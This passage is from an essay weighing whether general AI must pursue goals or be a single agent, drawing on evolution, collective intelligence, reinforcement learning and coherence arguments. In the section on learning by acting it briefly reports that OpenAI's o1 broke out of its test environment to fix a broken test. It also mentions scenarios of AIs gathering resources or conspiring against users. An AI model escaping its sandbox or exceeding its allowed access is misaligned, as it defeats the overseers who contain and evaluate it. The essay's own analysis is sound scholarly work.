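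The choice between these approaches matters greatly for Shulman and Bostrom's question. They compare a world in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Self-indication makes the first world 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, while self-sampling can leave the odds unchanged. For our question, the choice changes the probability that intelligence requires goals by about one percentage point, so we don't need to choose between the approaches.

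Octopuses avoid this problem, because we could have asked about general intelligence even if octopuses didn't pursue goals. But they share an evolutionary origin with us, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

### Evolution as an intelligence

We would learn far more from one general intelligence without goals than from another goal-pursuing animal, because the former would refute the claim that generality requires goals. Some writers think evolution might count as intelligent. It produced eyes, wings and immune systems without a plan, and it isn't an individual. If it is a general intelligence, it could show that general intelligence requires neither goals nor a single agent.

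Schull (1990), in *Are species intelligent?*, proposed that it may be scientifically fruitful to consider species intelligent, because a species evolves in a way that resembles how an organism learns. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) makes the resemblance more exact. A learning system overfits when it fits past examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Evolution can fail in the same way, by adapting how organisms develop too closely to past environments. Conditions like those that reduce overfitting in machine learning also helped natural selection find forms of development that adapt well to new environments.

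Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that evolution deserves the name General Intelligence "more than anything else". They object to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that an agent with a goal already has a problem to solve, and they think general intelligence starts earlier, when the problems take shape.

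Here the definition of intelligence determines whether a general intelligence must have goals, before anyone looks at an example. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as achieving goals, so a general intelligence without goals is a contradiction by their definition. Weinbaum and Veitas define the more general kind of intelligence as something that comes before goals, so their definition already implies that it can exist without them.

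Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, starts from the free energy principle, the theory that living things maintain their internal order by keeping their model of the world in line with what they observe. They can change the model, seek out conditions that fit it, or explore to improve it. Erden considers these activities a plausible definition of intelligence and suggests that the living world as a whole, and so evolution, might meet it, though he doesn't say definitely that it does. If he is right, evolution may not be an example of intelligence without goals, because seeking out conditions that suit you is close to pursuing a goal. By contrast, *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) holds that natural selection neither optimizes a reward signal nor minimizes a loss function (a measure of error that training reduces).

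Evolution clearly fails the usual test for AGI, because it can't translate a contract or check a proof except by producing creatures that can. That makes it a poor counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires goals. But anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that evolution is a general intelligence without goals can't consistently be more than 90% sure of that claim.

### Language models as a second example

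A language model is a better candidate, because it does the kind of work that people do. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?*, still called human general intelligence the only available example, but they were struck by how much language models could do. A model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) becomes able to perform an unbounded number of the tasks that machine-learning researchers set, though not an unbounded number of the tasks that humans do. Kanaya and Magine add that the systems of the time could not choose their own overall goals. If a model like this is general enough, then a system can be generally intelligent without pursuing goals of its own.

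A language model depends on the human example because it relies on what Erden calls a massive corpus of human language. People wrote that text for purposes such as selling things, winning arguments or getting help with their taxes. To predict how one of them would continue in an unfamiliar situation, a model may have to infer what would serve that person's purpose, which is one way it could pick up human goals.

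If a language model behaves as though it has goals, it may have learned them from human writing, so it adds very little to the evidence from humans. But a language model that is general and has no goals would refute the claim that every general intelligence must have them, even if its abilities came from human writing. Generality may still require goal pursuit somewhere in its history, if only by the people who wrote the training text. That gives developers no reason to build agents, because the text already exists.

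Kanaya and Magine reported that researchers disagreed about whether language models had any general intelligence. The case for calling models general has grown stronger since 2024 because they have become much more capable, but developers now also train many of them with rewards for completing tasks, which makes it harder to say that they have no goals. The best evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires goals would be a model that became general through prediction alone. Today's most capable systems don't provide that evidence, because their developers have combined prediction with training that encourages goal pursuit.

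### When the inference becomes a bias

The human case proves that a goal-pursuing individual can be generally intelligent, and engineers can reasonably take some encouragement from this. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the way evolution produced intelligence need not be the only way or the easiest one for engineers. Because of the selection effect, our existence doesn't even show that producing intelligence was easy for evolution.

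A researcher who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from the human case has to say how likely humans were to pursue goals if general intelligence doesn't require it. Suppose she starts at even odds and, after thinking about humans, gives odds of 9 to 1 that it does. This is justified only if human goal pursuit is nine times as likely with the requirement as without it. She must therefore believe that, without the requirement, evolution would have given a general intelligence goals only about 11% of the time, which a biologist could dispute. If she actually thinks that evolution nearly always produces goal-pursuers, and has no other grounds for 9 to 1, then she is treating the human example as stronger evidence than it is.

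She may well have other grounds. If she can explain why goals help with difficult work, and the explanation applies to machines as well as animals, she has something like the engineer's theory of lift. For instance, any scientist, human or artificial, needs some way to decide what to try next when an experiment fails. She might have noticed this by watching human chemists, and the reason would be just as good, but she would still have to ask whether people could make that decision for the artificial scientist.

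A researcher can easily go wrong by counting the human example several times. She might cite humans, octopuses, a definition of intelligence based on how people achieve goals, and a language model whose output describes plans. If she treats these as four independent reasons to expect goal pursuit, she will be far too confident, because octopuses share our evolutionary origins, and the definition and the language model both come from people.

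## Whether human intelligence belongs to individuals or to groups

Counting humans as one example of general intelligence requires deciding whether the example is a person or a society. Someone who pictures a person will tend to expect the first AGI to be a single mind. But chemistry was the work of many people, and a gifted child who grew up alone on an island would never develop even its basic equipment. Some writers conclude that AI researchers have misread their one example, because much of what humans achieve comes from culture, institutions and the division of labour.

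### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that inventions don't require heroic geniuses, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. People choose whom to learn from, and their social networks act as a "collective brain" that produces new ideas through lucky accidents, small improvements and the recombination of old ideas. They cite the incandescent light bulb, which at least 22 people had invented before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs a commercial success. They also cite Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection separately after both had read the same two authors and travelled among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on such cases because they know of no systematic comparison of where innovations come from.

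Henrich had earlier built a model of why the size of a group might matter. Each learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is unreliable, so the average learner falls short of the teacher by some amount α, but results vary, and a few learners surpass the teacher. The best of the *N* learners then becomes the next teacher. If β measures how widely the results vary, then under the probability distribution that Henrich used, the expected change in the best skill per generation is

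β ln *N* − α

Suppose that the average apprentice canoe-builder falls 10 points short and β is 2. With 100 apprentices, the best skill drops by about 0.8 points per generation, while with 200 it rises by about 0.6. The larger group keeps the craft and the smaller one loses it, although their members are equally clever. But each additional apprentice helps less than the one before. A group of about 148 can just maintain this craft, but a craft with twice the average loss would require about 22,000 people.

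Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which reports that islands with small populations had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. They sampled only ten societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 societies, where population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts.

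*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) found only eight studies that had compared population size with another possible cause, such as the risk of food running short. The Oceania study and one other supported the population-size theory, and the other six did not. Vaesen and his co-authors also object that Henrich's result depends on learners copying the most skilled person available. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from a parent, population size does not affect skill. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) defended the theory, citing research on laboratory groups, cities and languages.

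The laboratory evidence is mixed too. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sets of experiments in which people built up skill at complex tasks over several "generations" when they had more people to learn from. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people who saw one predecessor's paper plane gradually made planes that flew farther, while those who saw two or four predecessors' planes made no progress. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory.

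Population size is therefore a doubtful explanation of how complex a society's tools become. This only slightly weakens the broader claim that people depend on knowledge they could never have worked out alone. Vaesen and colleagues consider other explanations, including specialisation in different tasks, which is possible only in a group.

But this dependence doesn't show that intelligence belongs to the group. Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory requires individual brains that are good at learning, and they say that cumulative culture was more likely to develop among ancestors who could already learn well by themselves. Once a chemist has learned from her culture, she can plan and carry out months of work on her own. An artificial scientist trained on the scientific literature would acquire much of the same knowledge. Human culture can explain where an individual's abilities come from, but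 that is no reason to expect that AGI won't be an individual.

Katja Grace draws a more limited conclusion in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She disputes the argument that because humans overpowered other animals by being more intelligent, an AI more intelligent than a person would overpower humanity. An average person today can do far more than a Stone Age genius could, mostly thanks to other people's discoveries and cooperation. An AI could therefore outperform one person without outperforming humanity as a whole. This is a good objection to forecasts that measure human power by one individual. It is weaker if the AI has been trained on much of what people have written, since it would start with a large share of the modern person's advantage.

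### Measuring the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

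Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which Woolley and her co-authors call *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, compared with the 30 to 50% typical of intelligence tests for individuals. The 43% adds little information beyond the correlations, because if five tasks all correlate at 0.28, the first factor must account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%, of the variation. If the tasks were unrelated, it would account for about 20%. It is more informative that a group's *c* predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for its members' average IQ was only 0.18, which could easily be chance.

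A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found nearly the same factor, which explained 44% of the variance in performance. The final task was an architectural design problem. IQ predicted how well 63 people did on it alone, but *c*, not average IQ, predicted how well groups did. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ (0.15) and the highest IQ in the group (0.19), and somewhat more strongly with how well members could read emotions from pictures of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower *c*.

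These results suggest that a group's intelligence is largely separate from that of its members, but other psychologists have disputed this. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, attribute group intelligence mostly to the members' IQ. In their studies, average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, whereas a correlation of 0.15 implies about 2%.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-authored, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a strong general factor. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by its members' individual skill. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team. Only about half had been published, and the analysis left out studies by other researchers, most of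 whom had reached different conclusions.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), an analysis that did include other researchers' work, found that *c* predicted performance on other group tasks with a correlation of 0.26, half the figure from the checkers game. Only four of the studies had accounted for members' IQ, so the analysis could not settle whether *c* is more than IQ. In a 2024 experiment with 29 groups of students, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted the results better than one, and they relate the two to the distinction between acquired knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That is a small sample for choosing between such models, but members of the original team have since moved away from a single factor as well. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) divides collective intelligence into memory, attention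 and reasoning.

The dispute about IQ matters more to the bias argument than the number of factors does. But even if Woolley's figures are right, a group's members are still just as intelligent, and the group has a measurable ability in addition. *c* compares groups with one another, so a high score doesn't show that a group would beat its best member working alone. Experiments on small groups that work together for an afternoon are also weak evidence about companies or civilisations.

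### AI as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who work together at Google, call human intelligence "already a collective property, not an individual one". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense they consider the system more intelligent than the scribe. They expect people and AI agents to work in changing combinations, and they want digital versions of courts and markets to govern them. In these institutions, a role would matter more than who fills it, as it does with a judge or a juror.

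They also cite their own research on reasoning models, language models that write out their thinking before they answer. When developers reward such models only for correct answers, the models increasingly write something like a debate between several points of view. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate. Evans and his co-authors take this as evidence that good reasoning is a social process even inside one mind. But one model produces all the points of view in the debate, much as a single person can think of objections to her own plan. A researcher who expects a unitary agent could welcome the finding, since it suggests that one system can get some of the benefits of a group.

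Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, criticises the human template more directly in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He objects that AI researchers take human cognition as their baseline and forget that humans are social animals whose intelligence is largely social and cultural in origin. He wants engineers to combine computer science with economics and to design whole systems with social welfare as an explicit aim. Since economics mostly studies participants with their own interests, his proposal challenges the idea that AI should be a single mind much more than the idea that it should pursue goals.

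In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo argues that no individual human was intelligent enough to take over the chimpanzees' world, but millions of humans with a shared culture were. He expects something similar with AI even if developers train only one AGI, because they will want to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He still expects the members of such a collective to be agents. Unlike Drexler's services, each would be generally intelligent by itself, could switch between roles and might have large-scale goals.

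All of these writers, like someone who expects a single mind, could be accused of generalising from one example. We can explain why human civilisation took a collective form without supposing that intelligence requires it. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, as Muthukrishna and Henrich note, which limits how large a brain can grow. People also can't copy memories from one head to another, so they have to talk, write and divide up the work. An AI developer, however, can add computing power or copy a trained model. Anyone who thinks we shouldn't assume that AI will have goals just because humans evolved them should also not assume that it will form a society just because humans did.

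### Goals at two levels

Even if human intelligence belongs to groups, the people in those groups have goals. Inventors want money or fame, apprentices want to make a living, and parents want their children to learn. The culture as a whole, however, may have no goal. Muthukrishna and Henrich stress that a culture can produce complex designs without a designer, so nobody needs to have intended the canoe in its final form. The human example therefore suggests that a collective can solve many kinds of problems without having a goal of its own, at least when its members have goals.

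A group can also have goals of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and that their judgments are not just a tally of their members' judgments. Suppose a drug company's committee will start a trial only if a molecule is both effective and safe, and its three members vote as follows:

| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Start the trial? |
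|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Statistician | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but one majority considers the molecule effective, another considers it safe, and a third opposes starting the trial. To be consistent, the committee needs a rule for resolving such conflicts. If it votes only on effectiveness and safety and bases its decision on those votes, it will start a trial that two of its three members oppose. A company that follows such rules for years can keep pursuing an aim even after all its staff have been replaced. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas likewise write that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls.

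A forecaster who pictures AI as a company rather than a single mind might therefore still be right to worry about a powerful system with its own goals.

| | Do the members pursue goals? | Does the whole pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Human culture | Yes | Not obviously |
| A well-run company | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of the artificial scientist | Yes | Yes, if they cooperate on the cure |
| The pool of separate systems | No | No, though its users do |

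Only the pool has no goals at either level, and no human group is like that. If AI researchers have neglected the social side of human intelligence, correcting the mistake would give them a reason to consider many agents instead of one, but hardly any reason to consider systems that aren't agents.

### When many copies count as one

If a thousand copies of the artificial scientist shared one goal, they would have less reason than human colleagues to compete for promotion, keep secrets or leave for other jobs. A forecaster might therefore predict their behaviour quite well by treating them as a single agent.

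Donald Hobson, commenting on *AGIs as collectives*, doubts that there is always a fact about whether a system is one AI or several. He suggests two tests to make the question clearer. One is whether the parts have different ultimate goals and so might try to outwit each other. The other is whether both sides would still steer toward some outcome if every cable between two sets of computers were cut. The thousand copies would count as one agent on the first test, because they share a goal, and as many on the second, because each would keep looking for a cure. The pool would fail the second test, because each system would stop after returning its output.

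For a person, the two tests nearly always give the same result, so researchers who rely on the human template may not notice that they have to choose between them. For someone worried about a group of AIs conspiring against their users, shared goals matter most, and treating the copies as one agent is a reasonable precaution. An engineer who wants the project to survive a power cut in one building will care more about whether each part can work alone.

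However, copies of a model won't necessarily keep the same goals. If one spends a year negotiating with suppliers and another spends it reading toxicology reports, they will have different memories and instructions, and may come to disagree about what the project needs. Drexler's proposal to have one AI criticise another's plan depends on such differences. Developers would therefore have to test whether copies stay united.

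### Firms and single minds

A large drug company can do chemistry, argue a patent case and design packaging, a wider range of work than any one employee could manage. If such companies count as general intelligences, then we already have many examples that are not individuals. But they add little independent evidence, because every company so far has relied on people, who were already generally intelligent.

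A single mind might still do better than a group of equal total size. Ngo thinks that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, because the parts of one brain develop together and fit each other closely. Two colleagues have to communicate in words, which carry far less information than their thoughts. A manager may also take weeks to learn something that an employee has noticed, and the employee may have reasons not to mention it. An AI that held the whole project in one memory would avoid these delays. This is a reason to expect unitary systems that doesn't depend on mistaking a society's intelligence for an individual's.

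But groups have some advantages over a single mind. Ngo notes that people can reorganise a group much more easily than redesign a brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds", and humans improved those institutions many times while their brains stayed much the same. AI collectives may escape some of the limits on human ones, because their members could exchange data at any speed their developers allow. Developers would find a collective harder to retrain than a single agent, though, because it is difficult to work out how much each member contributed to the group's success or failure, and one member's attempts to learn a new skill can disrupt the others.

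Companies are sometimes taken as a model for Drexler's services, since both divide large projects into limited tasks. But employees bring general intelligence to their narrow roles, and a company depends on it whenever something happens that its procedures don't cover. If a laboratory's reagent supplier goes bankrupt, a purchasing clerk whose only job is to place orders can still see the problem, ring a competitor and warn the chemists that their delivery will be late. No company has ever had to manage with workers who understood nothing outside their own task. The success of human organisations is therefore good evidence that many general agents can work together, but it doesn't show that a pool of narrow systems could do the same work.

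## Reasons for building agents that do not rest on the human example

A researcher may prefer agents for good reasons that do not depend on the human example. A rough test of a reason is whether it would persuade an engineer who had never met a human or seen one think, plan or hold a job. She would know which tasks her customers want done and what they will pay, and she would have the usual computers and mathematics.

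### Delegation

People have goals and want them achieved. Someone who wants a cure for a disease would rather ask for the cure than for ten thousand separate steps toward it. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2019 that this shows only that the person and the AI together should pursue a goal. The pool of separate systems already meets that condition, because the people who run it decide what comes next. But Shah added that once an AI is much more capable than its user, the user will probably do best to leave most decisions to it.

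Some tasks leave an AI system no time, or no way, to ask a human for instructions. Chai and Railton (2025) give the example of a driverless taxi in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. The taxi would be no use to the public if passengers had to specify every action on the way, and it has to avoid accidents in a split second without consulting anyone. Some missile-defence systems give their operators only seconds to overrule the computer, and a drone submarine that must keep radio silence can't take instructions at all.

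The engineer would accept all this because it depends on customers being slow, busy or out of reach, not on how their minds work. She might still ask how long the AI needs to keep its goal. Shah imagined a person telling an AI each morning what to do, with the AI planning only as far as that evening. He thought such a system could be extremely powerful without any long-term goal, though he didn't think this would make it safe. Its user would have to spend a few minutes a day giving instructions, which the artificial scientist doesn't need.

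Customers also have reasons to limit what they delegate. Katja Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Trading firms let software handle large sums because people are too slow, but in 2012 a fault in such software cost Knight Capital $440 million. Delegation is therefore a good reason to build systems that pursue a goal for the length of a task, but a much weaker reason to give them goals that outlast it. It is no reason to prefer a single agent, since a customer can delegate to a group just as well.

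### Results beyond human examples

An AI that learns only by copying people will struggle to surpass them. Shah writes that goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known methods that let AI exceed human performance. As a case of an AI finding a solution that people might not have thought of, he cites the 37th move of a 2016 game between AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hardly any professional would have considered AlphaGo's move.

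AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to Chai and Railton, its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. This should impress engineers, and it counts against the view that agents appeal to researchers only because they resemble people, since AlphaZero became better at pursuing a goal by relying less on the human example.

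But a game has a clear winner, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. Shah doubted that the same method would produce a good chief executive. Developers would have to let the AI run one company after another, badly at first, and wait years to learn how each attempt went. He suspected they would need another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

The goal may also matter only during training. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggest moves and judge positions, with a search that looks ahead from those moves. Shah called the combination goal-directed but not the networks alone, though he expected the networks alone to beat an ordinary player. If he is right, developers could use a goal to produce a skill and then sell only the skill. An opponent might object that the networks are still goal-directed by the usual test, because the best prediction about them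 is that they will win.

Some systems surpass people without pursuing a goal even in this thin sense. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider it an agent because it only predicts. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured, so its examples were measurements of nature rather than human judgments. The engineer would conclude that she needs a goal-pursuing system mainly where nobody has a collection of correct answers to train a system on.

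### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton think that agency makes systems more intelligent as well as more useful. They describe agency as a set of capacities that work together, such as having goals, planning ahead and learning from mistakes. They count even a sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room as modest agents.

An agent can test its picture of the world by acting. It expects some result from each action, and if the result is different, it can correct the picture. Chai and Railton support this partly with examples from living things, noting that humans solve problems largely by taking action and that agency and intelligence evolved together. The engineer would set these examples aside because she has never met a human and because evolved creatures share an origin that machines don't.

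She would still accept that somebody has to act. If patients with a severe form of a disease have more of a certain protein, the protein may be causing the disease or the disease may be producing the protein. More records of the same kind won't settle which it is, but blocking the protein and watching what happens might. The artificial scientist could do that experiment, but so could a chemist, who would then add the results to the pool.

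Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that "tool AIs" will lose out to "agent AIs". Under the proposal he considers, tool AIs would only predict and advise, and people would approve and carry out every action. He argues that agent AIs, which act on their own and learn how to learn, will be more intelligent and more economically valuable. An agent can choose its own data, which can make an enormous difference.

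If a drug becomes toxic to cells at some unknown dose below 1,000 milligrams, a system that receives a fixed set of results needs about 1,000 of them, one for each milligram, to find that dose to within a milligram. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 milligrams and halve the remaining range each time. It needs ten tests if they are reliable, because 1,000 / 2¹⁰ is slightly less than 1.

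The engineer would find this calculation convincing because nothing in it refers to people. But the saving comes from choosing the tests, and a tool can do that too, by printing "try 500 milligrams next" and leaving the work to a technician. The agent's remaining advantage is speed. If the technician takes a day to respond each time, the tool needs ten days for what an agent with a laboratory robot might finish in an afternoon. Where each action is expensive or dangerous, a human check may be worth a day's delay.

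Branwen's broadest claim is that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". A system that only answers questions must still choose what to compute next and when to stop, and we can describe these choices as actions that earn a reward. The same description fits a program that picks its own training examples and never acts on anything outside its computer. Such a program would be an agent in Branwen's sense, but not much like the artificial scientist.

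Choosing data may also matter less than he supposes. Language models acquire most of their ability by predicting text collected beforehand, which has proved a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability. Agents can then be fairly small additions to a large model that doesn't act. In a 2018 talk, Drexler similarly described agents as useful products of AI technology rather than its centre.

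Two further arguments are about tools that become agents whether or not anyone planned it. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be cleverer than the rest, so the best plan may be to let it act. This argument doesn't depend on the human example, but the owner can refuse the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this pattern is general, forecasters have good reason to expect agents even from companies that would rather sell tools.

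### The mathematics of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives researchers a simple way to write down what a system should do. At each step *t* the system receives a reward *r*, and it should act so as to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the system earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, the total is 10. Without γ, both this total and the total for a plan that earned 2 at every step would be infinite, so nobody could use the totals to show that the second plan is better. Shah regards discounting mostly as a hack that keeps infinities out of the mathematics and makes learning more stable.

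This formula would appeal to the engineer because she could state nearly any task as a reward, compare two designs by a single number and reuse the same training method for chess and chemistry. These are reasons to study agents, but they aren't evidence that the first AGI will be one. Shah noted that the formula describes a system that optimizes over all future time, while systems in 2019 learned in separate episodes, such as single games, and mostly repeated what had worked before.

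If researchers expect agents because agents are easy to analyse, their mistake differs from the one that critics of the human template describe. So even if the field pays too much attention to agents, the human example may not be the cause. Mathematical convenience also favours a single agent. When one system learns, its surroundings can stay the same, but when several learn together, each keeps changing the problem the others face.

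### The money pump

Some writers think that capable systems will come to resemble the rational agent of economics because any other way of choosing wastes resources. Shah describes and criticises this argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to the argument, a system that departs from expected utility theory must be following a "dominated" strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

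The usual illustration is a money pump. The artificial scientist has a contract with one of three testing laboratories, A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap its contract for one it prefers. It starts with A.

1. It prefers C to A, so it pays $1 and moves to C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it pays $1 and moves to B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it pays $1 and moves back to A.

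Suppose an agent prefers a contract with laboratory A to one with B, B to C, and C to A. If it pays to trade for the contract it prefers each time, it can end up with the contract it started with and $3 poorer. After a hundred such cycles it will have lost $300. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's. If the agent gave each laboratory one fixed number and always chose the highest, nobody could take its money this way.

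A machine can lose money like this as easily as a person can, so the engineer would take the argument seriously. But it gives a system a reason to be consistent only if the system already has preferences. Nobody can pump money out of a program that translates contracts, because it doesn't trade one thing for another, so the argument gives a system like this no reason to acquire goals.

### Whether coherence rules anything out

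Shah objects that consistency with expected utility theory is too easy to achieve. Whatever sequence of actions a system takes, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else, so that the system has maximised its utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories of behaviour. Even the money pump can be read this way, since the artificial scientist might enjoy changing laboratories and consider $3 a fair price for three changes.

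*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped money out of her, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back. Likewise, a creature that lies on the ground twitching could be a perfect maximiser if it wanted exactly those twitches.

Grace notes that Drexler makes a related argument. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) contrasted agent-based models, which evaluate actions using a global utility function, with his model of AI services, which uses an objective for each task. A translation program that picks the most accurate sentence maximises only the accuracy of that translation, so its objective gives it no reason to acquire money or keep itself running.

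Defenders of the coherence argument have several answers. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function that rewards a particular series of twitches has to list them all, and an observer could write it only after the twitching was over. The goal "cure this disease" is short and lets the observer predict what the artificial scientist will do in new situations. Looking for such a description is a good way to recognise a goal-pursuer, but it doesn't show that capable systems will tend to pursue goals.

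Grace tries to show that they will. She first replies that coherence could matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it could make some behaviour more likely. She then argues that a system is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, not just preferences an observer could invent. She compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

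Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. If the program's goal is in fact for its user to have a good membership and more money, both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes these choices look sensible. A rival program without the fault would also have an advantage.

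Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a program that starts out caring about money and memberships is more likely to end up pursuing them efficiently than wanting an exact sequence of purchases. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and she notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

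Her argument restores some force to the coherence argument for systems that already have something like preferences, but it doesn't apply to the translation program. Even without the coherence argument, Shah expected people to build goal-directed systems by default, because it is easy to phrase what we want from AI as goals.

### How much goal pursuit the reasons support

These reasons all favour "goal-directed" systems, but of different kinds. Delegation favours a system that finishes its task, coherence favours one that makes consistent trade-offs, and the formula for reinforcement learning describes one that maximises its reward over all future time. Grace uses the vagueness of this term to object to the usual case for expecting dangerous AI. She describes a range of systems, from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep the room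 at the right temperature.

Most of what customers want may lie well short of that end. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so or tending to become more consistent. It would cope badly with surprises, such as a guest standing in the hallway, so customers would pay for more flexibility. But they would also pay to avoid systems that pursue a goal too thoroughly, if such systems cause damage whenever the user states the goal slightly wrong.

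Correcting an inconsistency does not always bring a system closer to having coherent preferences. A system has circular preferences if it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, it might decide to value the two equally. Its preferences would still be circular, because it would still prefer apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that most corrections work better than this one, but says she doesn't know.

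This vagueness offers a way to look for bias. A researcher might defend building agents by pointing to the driverless taxi, and then describe an AI that wants to survive, gathers resources and has ambitions of its own. The taxi example doesn't support those traits. She may have another argument for them, for instance that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources. If not, she may have taken them from the human example without noticing.

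### One agent or several

The reasons differ in how much they support each half of the template.

| Reason | Does it favour goal pursuit? | Does it favour a single agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes, while the task lasts | No |
| Results beyond human examples | Yes, at least in training | No |
| Learning by acting | Yes, if people are too slow to act | Slightly, since one memory can hold every result |
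| Mathematical convenience | Yes, as something to study | Yes, as something to study |
| Coherence | Only for systems that have preferences | Yes, if the members of a group disagree |

Coherence favours a single agent because a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members does. The drug company's committee might rank the three testing laboratories like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
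|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | A | B | C |
| Doctor | B | C | A |
| Statistician | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the committee votes on every swap, it will lose $3 a cycle, as the artificial scientist did. The engineer would see this as a good reason to have one decision-maker. But the committee could protect itself with a rule, such as ranking all the laboratories once and keeping to that ranking. Grace gives the example of a company that goes back and forth between three chief executives with different priorities. That company needs one consistent policy, which many people or programs could carry out together.

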